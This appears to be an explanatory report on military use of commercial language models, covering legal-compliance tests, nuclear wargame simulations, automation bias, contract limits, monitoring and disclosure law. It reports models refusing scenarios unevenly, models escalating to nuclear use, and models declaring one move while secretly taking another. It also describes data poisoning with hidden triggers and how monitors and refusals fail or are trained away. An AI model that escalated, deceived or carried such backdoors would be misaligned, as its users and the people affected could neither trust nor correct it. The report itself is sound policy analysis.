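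Even 92 percent compliance leaves 80 failures in every 1,000 legal tests. But the scenarios concentrate on hard cases, so this figure doesn't predict how often a deployed system would break the law. The study compares models only with one another, not with officers, who also make unlawful decisions. Three of the nine models, including Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro, served as the judges, though they had to follow the experts' checklists. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

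The poor results of the small models matter for weapons that must work without a connection to a data centre. Li and colleagues ran these models on a gaming laptop with a limit of five seconds per decision, but the models took about 30 seconds. Storing their weights less precisely, a common way to make a model smaller and faster, cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds, but legal compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. These results support OpenAI's argument that supplying a model only through the cloud keeps it out of autonomous weapons, at least for now. They provide little evidence about the narrower software that guides many drones, which recognises images and does not reason in words.

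Refusals are another kind of unreliability. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18 percent of the scenarios and Claude 8 percent. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, yet no model refused one from the former Soviet region, where the violence was just as great. A commander could not plan around such refusals, and they somewhat support the D.C. Circuit's worry that a model might decline a task when soldiers need it. However, these were ordinary commercial versions, and Claude Gov had looser safeguards.

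### Advice in a crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on crisis decisions in which a single language model controlled eight fictional nations. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented one day. On every turn, each nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and the third with no attack.

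The researchers scored each action from −2 for reducing tension to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the scenario with no initial attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Roughly 0.2 percent of the actions GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat took in that scenario were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, and several escalated suddenly, in ways the researchers could not predict.

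The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time. It once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The large difference suggests training can make a model much more restrained. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and developers have long since replaced all five models.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power against the other two models and against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Payne also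 simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme than the one the model chose. The opponent could not tell that this had happened.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had picked a slightly lower level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only about a quarter of the time.

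The game's rules partly explain the escalation. The side that escalates further on a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a model trying to win has a reason to escalate. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them dramatic and willing to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not return. The tournament had no human players for comparison, and they might also have learned that escalation helped them win.

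GPT-5.2's change of behaviour between games is stronger evidence. In games without a deadline, its peak escalation had a median of 175, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 out of a maximum of 1,000, and it won six of eight. The scoring rule was the same in both kinds of game, so it cannot explain the difference, although the scenarios also differed. An evaluator who had watched only the games without a deadline would have called GPT-5.2 cautious, perhaps too cautious, and a military that tests a model only in calm conditions could make the same mistake.

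A simulation can show that a model is capable of some behaviour and which changes in its instructions produce it, but not how often a deployed model would recommend nuclear use. A deployed model would get different instructions and real intelligence, and its users could ignore its advice. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a game. Rivera and colleagues told theirs that their actions had real consequences, but the models may still have treated the scenario as a game. The two studies also don't show that newer models are more warlike, because Payne's games began in a nuclear crisis and rewarded escalation. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more likely danger is that a leader accepts a model's advice too readily.

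### Do people trust models too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. Then they received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same exercise in 2022.

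When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to show the error, the cadets followed the advice in about 8 percent of cases and the public in 18 percent. These figures adjust for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment did not test the training, and the three years between the surveys make the comparison less reliable.

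Both groups more often made the opposite error, failing to follow a correct recommendation in about 45 percent of trials with AI advice, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. Too little trust can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification.

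The experiment supports the view that trained officers can use an imperfect model sensibly, but the cadets who took part had an unusually easy way to check the model. They could compare the aircraft with a guide, while an officer approving a target may have only the model's summary of hundreds of reports. Officers may also have less time for each decision. Kahn and colleagues describe an American unit of 20 people who used the Maven Smart System to match the targeting work of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

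Earlier research found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better models could therefore make fewer mistakes while users catch a smaller share of them. An army might still be safer overall, but it could not assume that the person in charge would notice a rare serious error.

### Weaknesses in commercial models

Even a careful officer would be unable to see some faults. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's 2024 change of policy, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue that militaries may need to keep commercial general-purpose models out of their systems entirely. They are most concerned about intelligence, surveillance and the search for targets, which they consider neglected in a policy debate that focuses mainly on chemical, biological and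 nuclear weapons.

Their security argument begins with the training data. Developers collect enormous amounts of text and images from the web, and an enemy who controls some of those pages can plant examples there, an attack known as data poisoning. A poisoned model might behave normally in every test and misbehave only when a particular signal appears, such as a marking that makes it label an enemy vehicle as civilian. The people whom developers pay to rate a model's answers could also corrupt it by rewarding bad answers on chosen subjects.

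Engineers who build safety-critical military systems normally guard against such tampering by recording where every component came from and who changed it, a practice called traceability. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for a commercial model, because there is no adequate record of its data or of much of the human labour behind it.

Commercial models also create a danger because they learn from ordinary people's personal information, including what they post and sometimes records bought from data brokers. Attackers can extract some of this information by questioning a model repeatedly, even without its weights. Khlaaf and colleagues found no method that reliably prevents such extraction, even in a model that has had further training. A hostile state could use the information to identify and watch people, perhaps including soldiers and their families.

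They also object to how developers argue that a model is safe. In defence engineering, a supplier makes a narrow claim that a test could disprove, for example that a sensor misses no more than a stated share of incoming missiles in heavy rain. A general assurance that a model is "safe" or performs well on benchmarks does not meet that standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) develops this criticism and warns that borrowed safety terms can mislead the officials responsible for military risk into approving systems with only "a veneer of safety".

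Khlaaf and colleagues show that these attacks are possible, but they do not document a poisoned model in military service. Their examples of deadly errors come from Israeli targeting systems in Gaza, which they acknowledge were not general-purpose models. Progress since 2024 has weakened their complaint about accuracy more than their complaint about security. An enemy may still have tampered with a more capable model if it was trained on web data of unknown origin. How much that matters depends on the model's job, since an enemy gains far less from poisoning a model that drafts leave forms than one that identifies vehicles.

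### Models tuned and tested for defence

Supporters of military AI can reply that armed forces could train a commercial model further on military material, run it on a closed network and test it for a particular job. Park and colleagues provide some evidence that the training helps. They trained a small model on American military publications and 255,000 questions and answers about defence, and then trained it to prefer better answers. Its score on their multiple-choice test rose from 72 to 86 percent. It beat other models of its size and one nearly four times as large, and it kept its general abilities.

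The small specialised model still scored below GPT-5, which Park and colleagues had not specially trained. For doctrine questions, a military may therefore get better answers from the strongest general model, although a small specialised one is easier to run and control. Park and colleagues also cite another defence model, EdgeRunner 20B, whose 2025 paper claims that it matches GPT-5 on military tasks while running on local hardware.

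Park and colleagues further trained Qwen3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, so any flaw hidden in its original training data could remain in their version. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence firm, paid for 96 percent of the project and employs three of the researchers. The researchers say the model is for research and should not be used to support real operations.

A military could avoid the problem of unknown sources by building its own model from scratch. Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to study this, but they warn that such a model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data to anyone able to query it. It would also be expensive and probably less capable than the best commercial models. Testing for the particular task is therefore the strongest part of the reply, but it requires enough people and time.

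### The Pentagon's capacity to test

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent, realistic trials with no failures. A perfect result on 136 scenarios, the number Li and colleagues used, would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 2 percent. Testers have to repeat much of this work for each new version, and Hegseth's 30-day schedule leaves little time for it.

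The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether equipment works under realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, a draft law would give the office new duties on autonomous weapons. Congress may reject the cut, and the armed services run their own tests, but a smaller central office would have fewer people to examine models that change several times a year.

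Users depend on those tests more than they may realise. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though that description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Trusting a tested system is sensible if the tests were good, but an officer usually cannot find out whether they were.

In some contracts, the Pentagon also asks AI companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should judge the risks instead.

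## Can limits on use be enforced after a model is handed over?

A developer that has secured a ban on using its model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons still has to enforce it. Tests before delivery show what a model can do, but not what soldiers will later ask it to do. Once the model is running on a classified network, somebody has to detect a forbidden use and then either stop it or impose consequences on the customer. A developer can try to do this in six ways, most of which achieve only part of it.

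| Means | What it can detect | What it can prevent | What it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Nothing by itself | Uses that officials avoid because the contract forbids them | Gives the developer a legal claim |
| Refusals trained into the model | Nothing that the developer can see | Requests that are plainly forbidden | Nothing |
| Real-time monitoring | Suspicious requests, along with many innocent ones | Flagged requests, if the monitor has power to block | Supplies evidence |
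| Hosting by the developer | Patterns of use, if the developer may read the logs | Use on devices without a connection, and whatever the filters stop | The developer can cut off the service |
| Cleared staff on site | Whatever the users let them see | Work that needs their help | They can report a breach, within secrecy rules |
| Right to end the contract | Nothing | Little, unless the military fears losing the model | The military loses updates, and a hosted model altogether |

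### What Anthropic could see

Judge Lin's August order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) has the best evidence on how a contract term works on its own. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards that detect harmful activity were much weaker because the monitor could not block requests or show Anthropic the risk scores it recorded.

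The only remaining limit was the usage policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit". The government did not dispute that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Bloomberg News later asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

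A company that cannot see how the military uses its model can still ask, but the question may be held against it. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about an overseas operation, the question became part of the Pentagon's case for calling the company a risk. At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the Justice Department lawyer James Harlow argued that no company executive has any business questioning how and why the military uses its technology, according to the live notes of Parloff (2026). If the government holds to that view, a developer with only a contract term cannot safely ask whether the military is complying with it, which is the simplest way to check.

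If Anthropic had learned of a breach anyway, it could have sued, but when the government breaks a contract, American courts usually award money and seldom order it to honor the contract. Much of the evidence would probably have been secret. The Pentagon also got Claude Gov through partner companies, which had agreed to the usage policy, so Anthropic's first dispute might have been with one of them.

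### Why the same facts undercut the sabotage claim

Anthropic's lack of access also damaged the Pentagon's case against it. In a declaration of March 17, Emil Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic's executives swore that they cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael did not repeat the claim and discussed only the risk in updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The government had also audited its existing copies of Claude for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

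Anthropic cleared itself of being a sabotage risk by showing that it could not enforce its own limits. To detect or stop any Pentagon use of Claude for mass surveillance, the company would have needed the kind of access that makes sabotage possible. A developer therefore has to trust the customer to respect its limits unless it has the power to enforce them, which makes it look like a threat to operations.

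That left Anthropic's control over future versions. In April the D.C. Circuit had asked both sides whether and how the company could affect its models "before or after" delivery. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin had treated the same factual question as decisive in her first ruling. The evidence she had ruled out interference after delivery, but not before it.

Harlow based the government's argument to Lin on the claim that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot inspect a frontier model in the same way, and that each update gives the developer a new chance to slip in a guardrail. Lin asked whether drones were so different, since a maker could hide a self-destruct command in the software of any shipment. In her later order, she observed that many sellers of defence software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

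### Refusals that travel with the model

Training is the only technical way to enforce limits on use after a developer can no longer access its model, and it doesn't require anyone to monitor the user. The D.C. Circuit recorded, for example, that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

Training a model to refuse works best when the request itself makes its purpose clear. The two disputed limits are harder to train because they depend on facts outside the conversation. An analyst might ask a model to list the vehicles in a drone image and rank them by military value. The model cannot tell whether an officer will review the list or software will send the first entry straight to a missile. Surveillance is also easy to split into small requests. One user might ask who owns a phone and another who lives at an address, and neither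 request looks like monitoring a population.

A developer could train its model to refuse anything that might contribute to either use, but the model would then also refuse much lawful work. Harlow pointed to the prompts that the commercial version of Claude had declined at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He said the Pentagon feared similar refusals when lives were at stake.

A military can also look for refusals and press the developer to remove them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare the results with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. In two of the documents The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon say these were drafts, released by mistake, and that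 the final contract has no such provision. A military that held a model's weights could also try to train the refusals away itself, though a contract might forbid it.

### Monitors, servers and engineers

A monitor examines what users ask, so it can catch requests that nobody foresaw in training. But breaches are probably rare, which makes them hard to pick out. Suppose soldiers send a million requests a day, of which 100 break the rules. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags one innocent request in 1,000 will raise about 1,090 alarms, only 90 of them real. If it blocks everything it flags, it interrupts about 1,000 lawful tasks a day, some of them perhaps in combat. If it only keeps a record, someone with a security clearance has to read the alarms afterwards. That person doesn't have to work for the developer. An inspector general could, in principle, have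 used the scores that Anthropic never saw.

A developer has much more control if it hosts the model itself. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the filters and other safeguards around its model. It also says it runs and updates classifiers, which are programs that sort permitted requests from suspect ones. It says this will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon stays within the agreed limits. A developer that runs the service itself can also switch it off, as SpaceX could with Starlink.

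If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has more power over its model during an operation than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon would then have accepted from OpenAI the sort of control it called a threat in Anthropic's case. OpenAI had agreed to all lawful uses, so officials may expect its filters to stop only what the law already forbids. They may also trust OpenAI's leaders more. OpenAI's control may also be weaker in practice than its post suggests, because a company working on a classified network depends on the customer for access to logs and buildings.

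OpenAI also relies on people. Its contract amendment of February 27, which The Intercept obtained, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and allows their deployment to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It describes their job as helping government staff install and use the system. OpenAI's post goes further, describing safety and alignment researchers with clearances as "in the loop".

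An engineer on site may notice a misuse that no filter would catch, such as an officer approving every target within seconds. But the engineer's job is to make the system work for that officer, and secrecy rules limit what engineers can tell colleagues who lack clearances. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, read the contracts as showing engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing, which would make them more a part of the military's effort than a check on it.

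### What is known about each company's terms

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. They cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 and some later amendments.

| Company | Shown by court findings or released contracts | Known only from the company or from press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limits by contract only, with no view of use and no control after installation | Little that matters here, because the court's findings cover it |
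| OpenAI | Engineers inside the military, and a "System Oversight" section that the government blacked out completely | Cloud-only supply, its own filters, safety researchers with clearances, and a right to end the contract |
| Google | Seminars for the military on "responsible AI", and no oversight section in the released papers | Its 2026 contract reportedly gives it no veto and may oblige it to remove safeguards |
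| xAI | No oversight section in the released papers | Acceptance of "any lawful use" or similar terms |

The blacked-out section may contain the powers OpenAI describes, or much weaker ones. OpenAI has published some of the contract's clauses, but those set out what the Pentagon may do with the model. The public has only OpenAI's word that the company controls the filters and can verify how the model is used.

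OpenAI's is the only contract for classified networks in the released set, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others, so the missing oversight sections do not prove that Google and xAI lack such terms. Google's position still looks weaker than OpenAI's because Google reportedly has no veto.

All four July 2025 agreements let the companies receive some sensitive information, including briefings on military missions and threats. Company staff were also to join the Pentagon in simulated exercises. A developer may therefore know more about the military's plans for its model than the findings on Claude Gov suggest. However, a developer that knows the plans may still not know how its model was used, and Amodei did not learn from these briefings what had happened in Iran.

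### Leaving, and what happens next

OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to find out about the breach. The effect of ending the contract would depend on where the model runs. A model hosted by its developer stops working when the developer withdraws, while one installed on the government's own computers keeps working but slowly falls behind newer versions.

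The customer may also not accept the developer's timing for ending support. While expelling Anthropic, the government demanded the company's help during the phase-out and threatened penalties if the company refused. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March, after the ban, that US Central Command was still using Claude in its bombing of Iran.

In the longer run, a developer's departure hurts the military only if no other developer can replace it. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems.

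A supplier's refusal is less likely to block the military when other suppliers can replace it. Suppose *n* suppliers have a model that is good enough for some use, and each refuses with probability one half, independently of the others. The military is blocked only if all of them refuse, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ, so each additional supplier halves that probability. The other rows of the table change these assumptions.

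| Assumption | One supplier | Four suppliers | Eight suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refuses independently, probability 1/2 | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Each refuses independently, probability 9/10 | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| One chance in five that all decide together, otherwise independent, probability 1/2 | 50% | 15% | 10% |
| Any of these, plus an adequate model that needs no one's consent | 0% | 0% | 0% |

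If a military has eight possible suppliers and each is 90 percent likely to refuse a use, at least one will probably agree to it. By May, eight companies besides Anthropic had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Not all of them build frontier models, so fewer could supply a model for a demanding task.

Coordination among suppliers also helps, though less than making each one nearly certain to refuse. If each of eight suppliers is equally likely to sell or refuse, the probability that all eight refuse is 0.4 percent. A one-in-five chance that they act as a group raises it to 10 percent. Staff who make the same demands of several employers could create that chance, as could a shared professional standard. Open agreement among competitors is riskier because antitrust law may treat it as an illegal boycott. OpenAI instead asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer,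 which could set a common minimum without such an agreement.

Suppliers can also all become less likely to refuse. Each of them watched the government punish Anthropic. If that lowered each supplier's chance of refusing to one in ten, four suppliers deciding independently would all refuse, and so block a use, in only one case in 10,000.

A developer that refuses is in a stronger position if its model is better than the others. If only one model can do a job, then *n* is 1 for that job, however many companies sell to the military. Hegseth's praise for Claude in February suggests that it was better than its competitors at the time. But the military decides what is good enough, and it may accept a worse model to escape a limit. People in the area of a strike would then be harmed by the extra mistakes.

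A supplier's refusal has some force for a while because replacing a model takes time and effort. Harlow told the court in July that the Pentagon expected to finish removing Claude by September 30, almost seven months after the order to do so. An agency is unlikely to switch over a marginal use, such as an occasional search that the supplier forbids, but it will switch for a use it considers vital or, as in 2026, to establish the principle that suppliers do not set limits. Switching also becomes easier once a military keeps several models ready, as Michael has said the Pentagon will.

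### Models that need no one's consent

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a military can run one on its own machines and train it further without telling anybody. The developer has no logs of this use and can't stop it by cutting off service.

Some open models come with licences that forbid military use. Meta's licence for its Llama models did so in 2024. That year, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had built a tool for military questions on an older Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. Within days it changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

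Refusals are not reliable in open models either, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI's main protection against autonomous weapons depends on keeping the model off the device, so it doesn't work for open models. Many autonomous weapons don't need a language model anyway. According to The Intercept, The New York Times reported in August on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software that ran on Nvidia chips.

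This leaves a closed model's developer with influence only over the tasks that open models do badly. In the military scenarios that Li and colleagues ran in early 2026, the large open models met fewer of the legal requirements than Claude did. An army that cares about the difference has a reason to want Claude until an open model meets its standard, so a refusal delays the army by roughly the time open models take to catch up. For surveillance, they may already have caught up, because they can probably link names, addresses and movements in bought records without difficulty.

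### What a limit achieves when nobody can police it

Even so, an unenforced limit can change what people do. Many officials follow a contract because they feel bound by it, and they can learn from a written limit which uses the developer considers dangerous. In January Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An officer who ignored such a warning and let a model choose targets would find it harder to claim that the resulting deaths were unforeseeable.

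Limits also cause delay. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and it was not due to finish replacing Claude until a year later. That much time could allow a legislature to act, or engineers to make a model more reliable. It is hard to tell what this delay prevented, because the Pentagon denies that it wanted Claude for either forbidden use.

Because the limits were in writing, the Pentagon had to ask for their removal, and the resulting argument made both sides' positions public. Officials have said they do not intend to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance within days of the first criticism. If a leak or investigation later reveals such surveillance, journalists and members of Congress can compare it with those promises. Even the wording in Google's contract that experts think is unenforceable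 could be used this way.

A contractual limit on use also gives a developer lawful grounds to leave. A company that withdraws over a use its contract allows may itself be in breach, and its customer can call it unreliable. If the contract forbids the use, the company can withdraw and explain why, as far as secrecy permits. The limit helps employees too, because they can report a breach of contract rather than just a personal objection. But someone has to tell the company about the breach, and the people most likely to know are soldiers, contractors and engineers with clearances, who may commit a crime if they tell the wrong person.

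## Can safety disclosure be required when the work is secret?

Secrecy rules can stop an engineer from reporting that soldiers misused a model, and can hide the model's failures from legislators who could restrict its use. Safety information could go to the military customer, a government evaluator, the legislature or the public. These audiences need different information, so a good reason to withhold a fact from the public may not justify withholding it from a congressional committee.

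### Who needs to know what

Suppose a model that finds targets in drone images mistakes trucks with a certain paint pattern for rocket launchers. An enemy who learned the pattern could paint old trucks with it and draw missiles away from the real launchers, so the Pentagon should keep the pattern secret. The enemy would gain much less from learning that the model had a serious fault and that the Pentagon had stopped using it.

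| Audience | What it needs to know about the fault | What others may properly withhold from it |
|---|---|---|
| Military customer | The pattern, when the error occurs, and what to use instead | The developer's weights and training methods, unless the repair depends on them |
| Government evaluator | The failed images, the developer's own test results, and access to the model | Very little from staff with clearances who are working on the case |
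| Legislature | How serious the fault is, which strikes it may have affected, and what the Pentagon did | Intelligence sources, and technical detail that has no bearing on oversight |
| Public | That a serious fault existed, who checked the repair, and which rules apply | The pattern, the operations, and anything else an enemy could use |

Developers have secrets of their own. A competitor could catch up faster by learning how a company trains its models, and a spy could steal the weights. Secrecy is a reasonable defense against both, but it protects the company's position as well as the country's security. An evaluator who doesn't work for a competitor or an enemy threatens neither. Avoiding embarrassment is a worse reason for secrecy, and the executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or administrative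 error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely check whether officials follow that rule, because they would have to see the classified information first.

### What developers already tell the Pentagon

The contract papers released in September 2026 show that developers already routinely disclose information to the military. The Intercept reported that all four July 2025 agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. Under it, the companies receive test sets built around military tasks, and in return they brief officials on how their models perform and on "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". Google also agreed to explain how adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings take place in classified settings. The agreements also schedule joint simulated exercises and forecasts by the companies of the risks from their future models.

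A developer who sees the military's test questions learns what the military needs, but may also train a model on them, perhaps by accident. The model's score then rises even if it is no better at the real job. The usual remedy is to keep a second set of questions that the developer never sees.

Besides objecting to the companies' conflict of interest, Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the forecasts published so far offer little evidence and emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Such warnings make a product sound powerful and its purchase urgent, unlike a warning that the model garbles one intelligence summary in fifty. Khlaaf argued that if developers choose which risks count, they take over a judgement about life and death that belongs to democratic institutions.

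The best argument for relying on developers' forecasts comes from the contracts, which describe the companies as having "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology and say that forecasts can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". An independent assessor cannot test a model that nobody has built, and a developer is usually the first to see a new ability appear. This argument applies only to predictions about future models, since outsiders can test current ones, and it gives developers no special authority to decide how much error is acceptable in a strike. The Pentagon could keep the forecasts, compare old ones with what happened, and leave decisions about acceptable risk to someone else.

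Khlaaf also saw the network break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed as a reason to doubt that the companies were fit to design safeguards. Those disclosures support her call for independent checks, but they also show why a customer should want developers to report on themselves.

### What reaches Congress and the public

Much less of this information reaches the public. The Intercept got its 400-odd pages only by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and many of the pages are heavily redacted. Later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

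The Pentagon was also slow to discuss testing. Soon after the July 2025 awards, a reporter asked its Chief Digital and AI Office what it had done to check whether the four companies' models could be trusted. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an official answered that the office was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and would not elaborate. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond. Anthropic said it did rigorous safety testing and did not share its weights, but it did not describe any tests for the Pentagon.

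Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the official's answer a missed opportunity. He said that when he ran the centre, he used to tell reporters that he would reveal nothing sensitive but owed people an account of testing. He thought officials could at least have said they would examine the companies' test methods. He also wanted to know whether the government had received any model weights, because with them it could do far more than prompt a finished model.

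The office had bought prototypes and said it would assess their risks during the work, so in July 2025 it may have had few results to describe. That excuse no longer applied by the following spring, when Central Command was reportedly using Claude in the war with Iran.

On July 6, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Hegseth ten questions about the agreements for classified networks that the Pentagon had announced on May 1. Warren (2026) asked for the full terms with all eight companies and any changes either side proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered another company narrower language than it offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms were still those of February 28. Other questions asked how the Pentagon checks AI-produced targeting information and compares the accuracy of different models. Warren requested answers by July 20, unclassified as far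 as practicable. She complained that the Pentagon's main public evidence of success was how much its staff used AI, with 1.3 million of them writing tens of millions of prompts in five months.

Secrecy justifies refusing to answer some of these questions much more than others. An enemy who knew which model helps choose targets in a particular theatre might know which weaknesses to look for. Disclosing the wording of a ban on domestic surveillance, or the fact that two companies have different terms, would reveal nothing about any operation. The Pentagon could describe in general terms how it checks targets and give the results to a committee in private. But it has no duty to answer a letter from one senator. A committee can issue a subpoena, which normally requires the support of its majority.

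Congress also used the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 to require the Pentagon to review how it secures its AI systems and report the gaps by August 31, as the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described. The act also created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for more advanced AI. LawAI warns that these officials might pass the job to subordinates, who could write a report that meets the legal requirements but leaves the hard disagreements for later. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth to arrange a briefing about the committee for congressional staff within 60 days.

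### The October 2026 Senate bill

Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, later proposed requiring developers to report regularly. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the main duties.

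| Subject | Status | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Security practices, who can reach the weights, suspected security incidents, and past cases of models evading safeguards or acting unprompted | Compulsory report to the Pentagon | The company certifies at least every 90 days that its information is still accurate and complete |
| National security incidents, such as stolen weights | Compulsory report to the Pentagon | Within 72 hours of discovery |
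| Material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | Compulsory report to the Pentagon | Within seven days of discovering that the problem is material |
| Security guidance for large AI contractors | Voluntary | No duty to follow it |

In June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have the Pentagon give AI contractors guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and watching for spies. The amendment states that contractors need not adopt any of the guidance. A company could therefore honestly report every 90 days that its protection against insiders was poor, though the Pentagon would at least know this and could buy from another company.

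Banks presented the bill as a defence against spies and insiders, and Gillibrand presented it as guardrails for powerful technology. Both descriptions fit, because the same report can reveal either a thief or a model that acts without instructions. This probably makes it easier for the two parties to agree on disclosure than on which uses to forbid.

The $100 million threshold would exclude a small firm that adapts a model for targeting under a much cheaper contract, although its errors could be just as deadly. The seven-day deadline starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time.

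Gillibrand's earlier bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), deals with that weakness by starting the reporting period when a reasonable person would think a behaviour likely to be material. The Pentagon would pass the reports to its technology and purchasing offices, Cyber Command and the AI security centre at the National Security Agency. It would also have to notify the armed services committees of both chambers within seven days. Congress could learn of stolen weights up to 10 days after the developer did, and of deceptive behaviour up to 14 days after. For the most dangerous uses, such as support for lethal targeting, the committees would get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each kind, with a summary of the tests. In extraordinary circumstances, notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment.

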